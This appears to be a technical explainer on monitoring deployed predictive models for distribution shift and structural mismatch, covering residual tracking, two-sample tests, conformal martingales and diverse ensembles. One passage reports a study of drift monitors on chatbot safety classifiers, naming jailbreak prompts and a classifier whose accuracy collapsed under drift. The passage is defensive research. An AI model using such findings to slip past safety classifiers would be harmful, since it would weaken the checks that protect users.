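# Detecting distribution shift and structural mismatch in deployed systems with diverse ensembles of models

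## Distribution shift, structural mismatch and what a monitor must do

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data it receives in use. Most working models eventually face it, for example when a hospital buys new scanners, customers change their habits, or a winter is colder than any on record. The shift is often harmless, but a model returns an answer for any input, even when the answer is bad, so someone has to monitor whether its answers are still good. Testing before release cannot replace this monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, that such tests mostly run in controlled settings, which leave out the dynamics of real use.

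A model is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction, such as a temperature into a day's electricity demand or a mammogram into a suspicion of cancer. It is deployed once it is in use, even partially. Its parameterisation is the set of functions it can express and the quantities its builders adjust to fit data. The straight line a − bT, where T is temperature, has two adjustable quantities, a and b, while a large neural network has billions. An ensemble is a group of models with the same task, and each model in it is a member. Members can share a parameterisation and differ only in their fitted values, or they can have different parameterisations, in which case they can go wrong in different ways.

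Consider a utility that predicts daily electricity demand from the temperature T, in degrees Celsius. The true relation, in arbitrary units, has three pieces:

- up to 16 °C, demand is 100 − 4T, because people heat their homes less as the weather warms;
- from 16 to 20 °C it is flat at 36;
- above 20 °C it is 36 + 3(T − 20), because air conditioners run.

The utility has records only from 0 to 15 °C, so every recorded day lies on the first piece. The true relation and a straight line that keeps falling fit these records equally well.

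Real utilities face the same problem. In December 2022, just before a holiday weekend, a winter storm lowered temperatures by a record 29 degrees Fahrenheit in twelve hours in the territory of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The forecasting model "had never seen the conditions", according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), and its forecasts of peak demand were about 8% too low on one day and 9% too low on the next. The operators had expected trouble with the forecast and scheduled extra capacity, and the emergency that followed came mainly from power plants that failed in the cold. Another grid operator, SPP, told S&P Global that its own forecast was off because it lacked historical data on wind chill that extreme.

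### Three kinds of shift

The product p(x) p(y | x) describes the data completely, where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each outcome is given that input. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the usual taxonomy of distribution shift in a table, where each type of shift changes one factor and holds the other fixed.

Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). When summer arrives, the utility sees new temperatures, but a 25 °C day needs the same amount of electricity as before. Concept shift changes p(y | x). If households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, a 5 °C day that used to need 80 units of electricity might now need 95, so the old relation between temperature and demand is wrong even though the weather is the same.

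Label shift, or prior probability shift, uses the opposite factorisation, p(y) p(x | y). The frequency of each outcome changes, but the inputs associated with each outcome keep the same distribution, as when flu becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference from covariate shift subtle, but under label shift p(y | x) can change. For example, if 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients cough, then a patient with a cough has a 31% chance of having flu when one patient in ten has it, and a 63% chance when three in ten do. A model that learned the first figure would badly underestimate the chance of flu after the shift.

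The three kinds of shift differ in how easily a monitor can detect them. Covariate shift, a change in p(x), can be detected from the inputs alone, but detecting a pure concept shift requires outcomes because the distribution of inputs stays the same. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected both kinds into a set of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of indicators that did not use outcomes detected the covariate shift in every monitoring window but never detected the concept shift. This limitation is a particular problem for fraud detection, because competent fraudsters try to keep their transactions looking ordinary.

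A monitor also has only recorded inputs to work from, and these can change when the world has not. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity drops, people may be listening less and be more likely to leave, or a failed database join may have filled the activity column with zeros while subscribers are as content as before. In the records, the failed join looks like a concept shift, because zero activity no longer has the same relationship to leaving. The cause also affects how well the model's performance can be estimated. Leest and colleagues used a standard method that reweights old data to resemble the new, and compared its estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) with the true score.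 When listening had really declined, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When the join had failed, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming no change.

### Harmful and benign shift

A shift is harmful if it makes the deployed model perform worse, and benign if it does not. At the utility, both kinds occur within a few degrees of each other. Suppose the deployed model is the line 100 − 4T. A week at 15.5 °C lies outside all the records, so it is a shift, but it is benign because the model's predictions are still exact there. A week at 18 °C is a harmful shift because the model predicts a demand of 28 when the true demand is 36.

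A classifier's error rate is the share of cases that fall in the region where the model is wrong, so data can shift within the region where it is right without changing its accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of foundation models for tabular data, describes four datasets where the data shifted with little loss of accuracy, covering hospital readmission, bank marketing, credit default and US census records. Five detectors that look for any shift, harmful or not, could all tell the old data from the new, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points on each dataset. That cut-off comes from a statistical bound for a sample of 1,280 cases, so "benign" here means a loss too small to establish with a sample of that size, though a hospital might well care about a loss of four points.

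In hospital data, the same prediction task can undergo shifts that harm a model's performance and shifts that barely affect it. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. The model lost little or no performance when it was trained on admissions before 2018 and run on each half-year afterwards. It got clearly worse when it was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and run on mixtures with a growing share of patients from other age groups. A monitor that raised an alarm at every change in the patients would have been useful in the second case, but would have raised needless alarms in the first.

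### Wrong values or wrong form

The shift taxonomy describes what happened to the data but doesn't identify what is now wrong with the model, which determines the repair. In a parametric mismatch, the model has the right form but the wrong parameter values, so refitting will fix it. In a structural mismatch, no parameter values make the model fit the environment. Let E(θ) be the model's expected error with parameter values θ. A parametric mismatch means that E is too high at the current θ but acceptable at some other θ. A structural mismatch means that the minimum of E over all permitted θ is too high.

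The heat pumps, a concept shift, caused a parametric mismatch. If cold-weather demand is now 115 − 4T, a straight line with a = 115 fits as well as the old one did. Summer, a covariate shift, caused a structural mismatch, because demand falls and then rises with temperature, which a straight line cannot do. If true demand is 60, 36 and 66 on days at 10, 18 and 30 °C, the line will miss at least one of them by 13.2 units or more, whatever the values of a and b. The pairing could just as easily have been reversed, because the two classifications are independent.

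Whether a mismatch is structural also depends on the conditions the model has to cover. The line 3T − 24 is perfect if the model only has to cover days above 20 °C. Refitting a single model every season can therefore hide its mismatch, since each fit only has to cover one season's conditions.

Ladnik (2026), in *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization*, draws the same distinction for machines that estimate their own dynamics as they run. In one simulation, the controller corrects a parametric mismatch by refitting. It starts with a parameter of 1 where the true value is 1.4, and after two seconds of motion it estimates 1.403. If refitting does not restore good predictions, Ladnik advises ending the refitting, declaring a possible structural problem and switching to a safe mode, such as a cautious backup controller. Ladnik says "possible" because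 a short record generally cannot prove that the model's form is wrong. PJM's misses of 8 or 9% on two days of one weekend, for example, could mean that the model needed new coefficients or that it needed a new term for sudden cold.

### The monitor's task

At each step, a monitor receives the new input and the model's prediction for it. Sometimes it also receives the outcome, usually later, and can then compute the residual, the observed outcome minus the predicted one. It also has a reference from a period when the model worked well. At every step, it either carries on or raises an alarm.

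*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise definition of harmful shift. Let R₀ be the model's expected loss under normal conditions and let R̄ₜ be its expected loss averaged over all steps up to t. The shift is harmful once R̄ₜ exceeds R₀ + ε, where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses. Averaging over all steps can long delay an alarm. Suppose a model runs normally for 1,000 days, then its loss jumps by 0.20 and stays there, against a tolerance of 0.05. The running average does not cross the threshold until day 334 after the jump. By this definition the shift is not harmful before then, so even a perfect monitor would raise no alarm. An average over only recent days would cross the threshold much sooner but would be noisier.

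A monitor can be judged by its detection delay, which is the number of observations between a change and the alarm, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it raises an alarm when nothing relevant has changed. Either could be reduced to zero alone, by always raising an alarm or never raising one. Keeping both low is hard because random variation can look like a change for a while, and the usual way to tell them apart is to wait for more data. Nguyen and colleagues tested several methods, including one that compares a model's outputs before and after a possible change. They held its false-alarm rate at 10% and gave it tissue images from a different hospital, on which the model was known to do worse. It flagged the change in 16% of trials with 10 images, 38% with 20 and 87% with 50.

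False-alarm rates need to be compared with care because papers define them over different periods. Nguyen and colleagues set a rate per batch of data. At 5% per batch, with independent weekly batches, an operator should expect two or three false alarms a year and has a 93% chance of at least one. Zhang and colleagues instead bound the probability that a monitor raises any false alarm, however long it runs. At the same 5%, this is a much stronger guarantee, but a monitor that provides it generally takes longer to detect a real shift.

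### Late and missing outcomes

The utility in the example learns the true demand from its meters within a day, but many operators wait much longer. A lender learns of a default months after making the loan, and never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. An operator may discover fraud only when a customer complains. Solozobov calls the interval between a decision and its outcome the blind period.

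Breast-cancer screening has one of the longest delays between a prediction and its confirmed outcome. The United Kingdom screens women every three years, and Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for 39 months after a mammogram to establish whether there had been a cancer to find. By that standard, the outcome for a mammogram from January 2023 is not complete until April 2026. In 2023 the same team ran Google's mammography system silently at two London screening services, with a decision threshold they had set on 2016 data. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team adjusted the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

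Noticing this required no outcomes, because the recall rate is a property of the system's own output. The model still ranked cases about as well as before, judging by the cancers that screening found at the time, so the fault looks mostly parametric, meaning that one number needed changing. A shift that caused the system to miss cancers would have been much harder to see, because screening detected cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. If the system had begun to miss a third of those cancers, its recall rate would have dropped by about a quarter of a percentage point, and Kelly and colleagues describe substantial variation from week to week.

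Waiting for the outcomes does not fully solve the problem either, since the informative ones are rare. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022, then counted the cancers that surfaced after a clear result. The count, published in January 2026, was 82 with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. With so few cases, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it.

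## What a single model can notice about its own errors

A monitor of a single deployed model can use the model's inputs, its outputs and, once outcomes arrive, its residuals. Residuals are the most direct evidence of error, and they can reveal a problem very quickly when outcomes are prompt. On the first 25 °C day of the year, the utility's line 100 − 4T predicts a demand of 0, but the next morning the meters show 51, an error large enough to justify an alarm on its own.

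### Residuals

Most errors are smaller than that and mixed with noise, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence over many residuals. Ordinary statistical tests suit this poorly because each rerun adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) repeatedly ran a test at the 10% level on up to 1,000 simulated observations with no shift, and the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks keeps the overall probability of a false alarm within 10% but makes real shifts harder to detect.

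Their own method tracks the model's risk, meaning its expected loss, with a bound that holds at every step at once. The monitor computes an upper bound on the normal risk from old data with known outcomes. As new outcomes arrive, it updates a lower bound on the average risk since deployment, and it raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. For a classifier that got 10% of old cases wrong, with a 2.5-point margin for sampling error and a 5-point tolerance, the alarm comes once the lower bound on the new error rate passes 17.5%. If the loss is bounded and the observations are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator sets in advance, whatever form the shift takes.

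Risk tracking is good at ignoring benign shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then ran it on distorted ones. The distortions they show include blurring and a zigzag across the digit, but only moving the digit within the frame consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm. That is arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye, so an operator who judged the shifts by looking at the images would have misjudged which ones were harmful.

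When outcomes are scarce, a monitor can supplement them with predicted ones. Zhang and colleagues get these predictions from a second model or from the deployed model itself. The monitor computes the average loss against the predicted outcomes, then adds a correction equal to the true loss minus the loss against predictions on the few inputs with real outcomes. This correction removes the bias however poor the predictions are, and good predictions also reduce the noise in the estimate. In a test with increasingly noisy images and an allowed false-alarm probability of 25%, the monitor received one real outcome and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true average risk crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 when it used real outcomes alone. A monitor without any real outcomes never raised an alarm.

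Outcomes arrive fastest when a model predicts what its own sensors will register next. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, studied this in video games, mazes and simulated robots. A world model is a model, here a neural network, that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. At each step, the network estimates the current state from the past and the new image together. The monitor compares this full estimate with three poorer ones, which use the past alone, the image alone, or neither. It raises an alarm if

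D(past alone) > D(neither) − D(image alone),

where D measures how far an estimate is from the full one (it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Normally the past predicts the new image well, so the left side is small. After a change it grows, and nobody has to tune a threshold.

This monitor's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. A five-member ensemble with tuned thresholds had rates between 5% and 68%, and took about 500 times longer to run on the video games and over 1,000 times longer on the robots. When the researchers made the cars invisible in Freeway, a road-crossing game, the single model raised an alarm at the first possible step. Subtle changes in dynamics were much harder to detect. After a change in the damping of a four-legged robot, the alarm took 90 to 113 steps on average.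 The monitor's scores distinguished changed from unchanged motion barely better than guessing, and the ensemble did no better.

A large prediction error can also mean that the model never learned that part of the world. In one maze, the agent had always walked from left to right in training, so the back of a door set off an alarm even though the door had not changed. Training the agent from both sides raised the monitor's accuracy in this maze from 0.49 to 0.91.

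Residuals provide no evidence about conditions the model has not yet encountered, or about cases whose outcomes are never observed, such as loan applicants the lender rejected.

### Confidence and scores

The model's outputs are available immediately, and an obvious one to monitor is its confidence, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to its answer. If the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, its average confidence estimates its accuracy without outcome data. But a shift can destroy the calibration, and Zhang and colleagues object that the calibration assumptions behind outcome-free monitors are hard to check. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, cites work by Sahoo and colleagues on safety classifiers, which score how harmful a chatbot prompt is. In that work,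 a small drift in the classifiers' internal representations made their accuracy collapse while their confidence stayed high.

A monitor can instead check whether the whole distribution of scores has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for two samples of numbers. For every value x, it computes the share of each sample at or below x, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. The result is 0 if the samples have the same distribution and 1 if their ranges do not overlap.

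Leong applied the test to four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, such as paraphrased harmful prompts and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's restrictions). Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, and the monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with as many from the start of the stream. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and none on a parallel stream without a shift. In the remaining runs, it raised an alarm too early or also raised one on the unshifted stream. With the 100-score window, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts.

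These numbers are good, but they don't measure failure. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfectly working classifier's scores would have risen sharply. Leong therefore describes the result as detection of a constructed change in scores and makes no claim about lost accuracy.

A monitor can also raise false alarms when harmless traffic changes. Leong set one classifier's alarm threshold on uniform harmless prompts, then ran the monitor on a harmless mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, so the remedy is simple if the operator knows what normal traffic looks like.

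### Tests on the inputs

The KS test works the same way on the inputs, one variable at a time. The benign week at 15.5 °C and the harmful week at 18 °C lie entirely outside the utility's records, so both give the maximum result of 1. If households install heat pumps and the weather stays the same, the result is 0, even though the line 100 − 4T is now 15 units too low.

Other tests handle many variables together. A kernel two-sample test compares pairs of cases and indicates a shift if cases within each sample resemble each other more than they resemble cases from the other sample. A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and indicates a shift if it does clearly better than guessing. Both tests measure how different the samples are, but neither uses outcomes, so they cannot detect a pure concept shift or separate harmful shifts from benign ones.

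In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) examined how such tests behave when run daily. Singh drew daily batches from a US census dataset with 14 variables, first with no change for 30 days, then with people's ages gradually rising by 5 to 20 years. One of the tests was the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a variable into bins (ten in this study) and compares the share of cases in each.

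| Test | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Shifted days flagged, ages +5 | Shifted days flagged, ages +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| Kernel | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The stability index failed with small batches because fifty cases in ten bins average five per bin, and chance alone changes such small counts a lot. The low KS figures are harder to trust, because a single test at the study's 5% level should give about 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, well above the reported 0.2 to 0.4. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold, corrected for testing many variables, substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables list identical counts with and without it.

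The kernel test failed completely for Singh, but one that Leong ran on the safety classifiers' internal representations detected all 120 shifts at the first full window. Singh had changed one variable out of 14 and used the default kernel settings. Leong had made a far bigger change, replacing harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale turns a stream of such signals into a series of bets that the data have changed. The monitor gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the size of its residual. It then computes p, the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score (with ties broken at random). If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

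Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each case. A very strange case with p = 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 1.49, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so the gambler can expect no profit. If the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the betting goes on. With this bet, the alarm needs at least 12 cases, because 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

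A standard martingale reacts to any change in the scores, including an improvement. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated a shift in US medical-spending data. The standard martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals contained the true value more often after the shift.

WATCH, their own system, avoids this by running two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs, and its strangeness score is the distance to the nearest known case. The other uses prediction errors. When the input martingale grows large, the system estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and reweights the old cases to match, so the error martingale stops treating the new mix as strange. An operator can then read the pair as follows:

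- If only the input martingale grows, there is a covariate shift that the system can adjust for.
- If both grow, the covariate shift is too extreme for reweighting, usually because the old data contain too few similar cases.
- If only the error martingale grows, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, which is a concept shift.

The experiments used data on medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors, and each of these patterns appeared where it should in the medical data. The diagnosis assumes that only one kind of shift happens at a time. If new patients arrive just as a disease changes, both martingales can grow, and the operator will mistake a concept shift for an extreme covariate shift.

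Prinster and colleagues also compared detection delays for concept shifts, with the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%. WATCH needed 116 to 190 observations on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 475 to 813 for the risk tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Part of the gap probably arises because risk tracking used only whether an outcome fell inside the prediction interval, while WATCH's martingale used the rank of the error. When the researchers required only an average of 20,000 steps between false alarms, the gap nearly closed, with delays of 102 to 156 observations for WATCH and 111 to 193 for risk tracking, and no real difference on the bike data. The original proof of the false-alarm guarantee omitted an assumption, which the researchers have since added. The covariate-shift test in these experiments satisfies that assumption.

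Martingales can also help with diagnosis when no outcomes arrive. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. They put one martingale on the camera images and another on the system's outputs. A degraded camera should change the images but not the distribution of outputs, whereas an unfamiliar airport should change both. Each bet was on whether a neural network could tell new samples from old ones. The alarm for a degraded camera came after 14.9 samples on average, compared with 38.1 for a conformal martingale. Their betting rule allows no alarm before the 13th sample, so the network must have guessed right almost every time. A camera bad enough to corrupt the steering estimates would change the outputs too, so the diagnosis would no longer be reliable.

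### How refitting absorbs a mismatch

Many deployed models refit themselves as data arrive, which can remove the evidence a monitor needs. Suppose the utility responds to its first hot days by refitting the line on days at 25 to 30 °C. The new line, 3T − 24, matches demand exactly on those days, so the residuals vanish and the alarm stops. At 5 °C it predicts a demand of −9, but the true demand is 80. The structural mismatch is as bad as before, but it now affects only temperatures that will not occur for months.

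The fitted line's prediction interval offers little protection. Suppose demand has daily noise with a standard deviation of one unit, and the utility refits on 30 days spread evenly over the hot range. The standard formula then gives a 95% prediction interval at 5 °C of about −15 to −3. The formula widens the interval for temperatures far from the data, but it assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. Input tests also stop detecting the shift if the operator updates the reference data along with the model, because hot days then count as normal.

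If the model is refitted often, the mismatch may never produce a large residual. Suppose the temperature falls by one degree a day from 30 to 0 °C, and each day the utility refits its line to the latest two days. The next day's prediction is exact except at 19 °C, where it is 3 units too low, and at 15 °C, where it is 4 units too low. A monitor with any reasonable allowance for noise would miss both errors. But the slope of the line has gone from 3 to 0 to −4, so the evidence that the model has the wrong form is now in its parameters.

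Ladnik lists signs of this kind for controllers that refit as they run. One is that the estimates change substantially when the data window moves slightly, as the slope does here around 20 and 16 °C. Another is bias that returns after refitting. If the data include days at 10, 18 and 30 °C, every newly fitted line is too high on the mild day and too low on the cold and hot ones. A third is parameters that keep ending up at their bounds. Suppose the utility's engineers had allowed only slopes of zero or below because warmth reduces heating. On days spread evenly from 25 to 30 °C, the best permitted line is flat at 58.5, which is 7.5 units too high at 25 °C and 7.5 too low at 30 °C. The bound makes the summer predictions worse but keeps the mismatch visible.

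The basic check for these signs takes almost no extra computation, because a controller that estimates its own state has usually computed the next prediction already. Ladnik reserves the more computationally demanding diagnostics for errors that persist. The signs are only suggestive, because delays or unknown outside forces can produce the same patterns.

Ladnik also recommends accepting a refit only if it predicts well on data that it did not use. This catches a model that has fitted noise, but the result depends on the test data. The line 3T − 24 fits other hot days perfectly but fails on any winter day, so the utility has to keep some winter days for testing. Stored data also help to distinguish a wrong form from a concept shift. If the heat pumps have changed the relation, a 5 °C day now needs more electricity than a 5 °C day in the records. If only the form is wrong, it still needs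 the same 80 units. The utility has to wait for a cold day to make that comparison, but if it has also kept the old line, it can calculate in July that the two lines differ by 89 units at 5 °C.

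## How the members of an ensemble are made to differ

A utility that keeps its old line next to the refitted one already has an ensemble of two members. It could have built a more useful ensemble before the first hot day by fitting three different forms to its records from 0 to 15 °C:

- the line, 100 − 4T, which keeps falling;
- the floor, 36 + 4·max(0, 16 − T), which falls until 16 °C and then stays flat;
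- the V-shape, 36 + 4·|16 − T|, which falls until 16 °C and then rises just as steeply.

Below 16 °C, max(0, 16 − T) and |16 − T| both equal 16 − T, so all three forms reduce to 100 − 4T and fit the records equally well. Above 16 °C, their predictions diverge quickly.

| Temperature | Line | Floor | V-shape | True demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 15.5 °C | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
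| 18 °C | 28 | 36 | 44 | 36 |
| 25 °C | 0 | 36 | 72 | 51 |
| 30 °C | −20 | 36 | 92 | 66 |

At 30 °C all three members are wrong, and so is their average of 36. Their spread of 112 units is still useful to a monitor, because it shows that the prediction depends almost entirely on which form the engineers chose. On the benign 15.5 °C day the spread is zero, so a monitor of the spread would not flag the shift, although the KS test on temperature flags it as strongly as it can.

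Fitting constrains a model only where there are data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, consider all functions in a parameterisation whose expected error on the original data is at most ε. When ε is small, any two of these functions give nearly the same answers on such data, so more testing on the same kind of data cannot show which one to prefer, but they can differ a lot on other data. In their example, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest as treatment when they are X-rayed. A classifier can learn to rely on the drain, and it then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

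An ensemble is a sample from this set, and the way its builders create differences determines how much of the set it covers.

### Starting weights and training data

The easiest method is to train the same neural network several times from different random starting weights. The result is called a deep ensemble. Its members end up with different weights, but Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022) point out in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* that distance between weights does not guarantee a difference in behaviour. For example, the models 36 + 4·max(0, 16 − T) and 36 + 2·max(0, 32 − 2T) have different parameters but give the same prediction at every temperature T.

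Random starts can work in principle. Suppose every member has the form

36 + 4·max(0, 16 − T) + c·max(0, T − 16),

where c is the slope above 16 °C. The line has c = −4, the floor has c = 0 and the V-shape has c = 4. The last term is zero on every recorded day, so fitting the records never changes c, and each member keeps whatever value it started with. The members would then fan out above 16 °C. But training often includes a small penalty on large weights, which would shrink c towards zero in every member until they had all become the floor.

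Neural networks similarly tend to settle on the simplest function that fits, which is known as simplicity bias. When Lee and colleagues trained networks independently on a task with three informative inputs, the networks all relied on roughly the same mix of the three. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) counted how many different answers five image classifiers gave to the same image. With different random seeds, the average was 1.05 on ordinary images and 1.19 on the most heavily corrupted ones, out of a possible 5. Varying the training settings as well raised the 1.19 only to 1.32. These classifiers shared a pretrained network and differed only in its last two layers, so fully separate networks would probably differ more.

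Builders can also give each member different training data, usually by drawing a random sample of the records for each one (bagging). At the utility, every sample would still come from days between 0 and 15 °C. Suppose demand has daily noise with a standard deviation of one unit, and each member is a line fitted to its own 16 days, one at each whole degree. At 30 °C the members' predictions would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 units around −20, but the true demand is 86 units away from that value. More records would reduce the spread but not the error. This kind of ensemble measures parameter uncertainty, the range of parameter values that the data allow within one form, so its members can agree closely even when that form is wrong.

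Splitting the data by condition is more informative than sampling at random. If the utility had records for a whole year, a line fitted to the cold days and a line fitted to the hot days would give different predictions at almost every temperature. This would be good evidence that no single line fits the whole year.

### Input features and selection among good models

Members that use different inputs can respond differently when one input changes or breaks. At the music service with the failed database join, a member that predicted cancellations from payment history alone would have been unaffected, and its disagreement with the others would have pointed to the fault.

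Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, use this idea to select an ensemble from many equally accurate models. They call it a Rashomon ensemble, after the name statisticians use for a set of models that perform about equally well. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the input features, and keep those with an error close to that of a reference model.
2. For each model, compute how much each feature contributes to its predictions.
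3. Perturb some held-out data and measure how far apart the models' predictions move.
4. Group the models by their explanations and their responses to the perturbation, and choose contrasting models from different groups.
5. Let the chosen models vote, and treat a vote near 50% as a warning that the data may be unfamiliar.

Zuin and Veloso's ensemble performed best in most of their simulated drift scenarios. It beat other ensembles by up to 0.20 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the gains depended on a large share of the sampled models being good. Selection is limited to the models that were sampled, so if every candidate is a straight line in temperature, a V-shaped one cannot be selected.

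### Architecture and functional form

For simple models, changing the functional form is the most direct way to expose a structural mismatch. A linear formula cannot follow a curve, and a formula with a fixed minimum cannot follow a rise in that minimum, so the two fail under different conditions. Engineers still have to think of the forms to include, and three formulas that use only temperature will all miss an effect of wind.

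For neural networks the distinction is less clear. A large network of almost any architecture can represent almost any function, so the architecture mostly affects which well-fitting function training finds. That can still make a big difference. In *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch tested image classifiers on pictures with lines drawn across them. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76% to 35%, while that of a transformer of similar size fell from 81% to 55%.

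Rosales and colleagues also compared an ensemble of mixed architectures with three ResNet-50s trained under a penalty for making similar predictions. They used an index that is 0 when all members give the same answer and rises towards 1 as their answers spread out. On misclassified images with lines, the mixed ensemble scored 0.77 and the ResNets 0.69; on misclassified clean images, they scored 0.51 and 0.46. The mixed ensemble's advantage was modest, but it required no special training. Mixed ensembles were not reliably more accurate than their own best member, a result that bears on a wider dispute over whether diversity helps.

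### Training members to disagree

Builders can also make disagreement part of the training objective. One loss keeps every member accurate on the labelled data, and another penalises agreement on unlabelled inputs from a different distribution. The utility has no summer demand figures, but it can easily get summer temperatures. In the model with slope c, the first loss does not constrain c, and the second drives the members' values of c apart. For a numerical prediction, the engineers would have to cap the second loss, or the slopes would separate without limit. The main methods are for classifiers, which have a fixed set of answers.

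Most of this research aims to find one member that stays accurate after a shift. A monitor only needs members that disagree wherever the deployed model might be wrong.

D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), trains members one after another. The first is an ordinary classifier. The second minimises its error on the labelled data plus a weight α times an agreement penalty, which for two classes is

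−log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)),

averaged over the unlabelled inputs. Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first member assigns to class 0, and so on. If both members give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If they give 0.9 to opposite classes, it is 0.20. (Training a critic to disagree with a deployed model follows the same principle.)

In one test, the colour of a handwritten digit perfectly predicted its label during training. For example, every 1 was pink and every 5 was orange. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so an ordinary network was only 12% accurate once the colours were random. The better of two D-BAT members was 90% accurate. Another test used tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80% to 93% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 89% with unlabelled images from a different hospital.

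Pagliardini and colleagues also tested how the ensemble behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which is what matters most for monitoring. They trained four members on five classes of images and then showed them images from other classes. An ordinary deep ensemble often gave its answer a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT ensemble usually gave its answer a probability below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was almost the same, at 92% and 91%.

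The method can fail if the unlabelled data are too easy to tell apart from the training data. The second member can then match the first on familiar inputs and give the opposite answers on all others, without learning any new feature. This would be a serious fault in a monitor, because the members would disagree about every unfamiliar input, including benign ones.

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, addresses a related problem. Two members that always give opposite answers disagree completely, yet both may be using the same feature. DivDis therefore makes the members' answers statistically independent. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a member, and it minimises the sum of three losses:

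- the prediction error of each head on the labelled data;
- the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's;
- a regulariser that keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that no head gives the same answer to everything.

With two equally common answers, the mutual information is 0.69 if the heads always agree or always disagree, and 0 if they are independent and so agree half the time.

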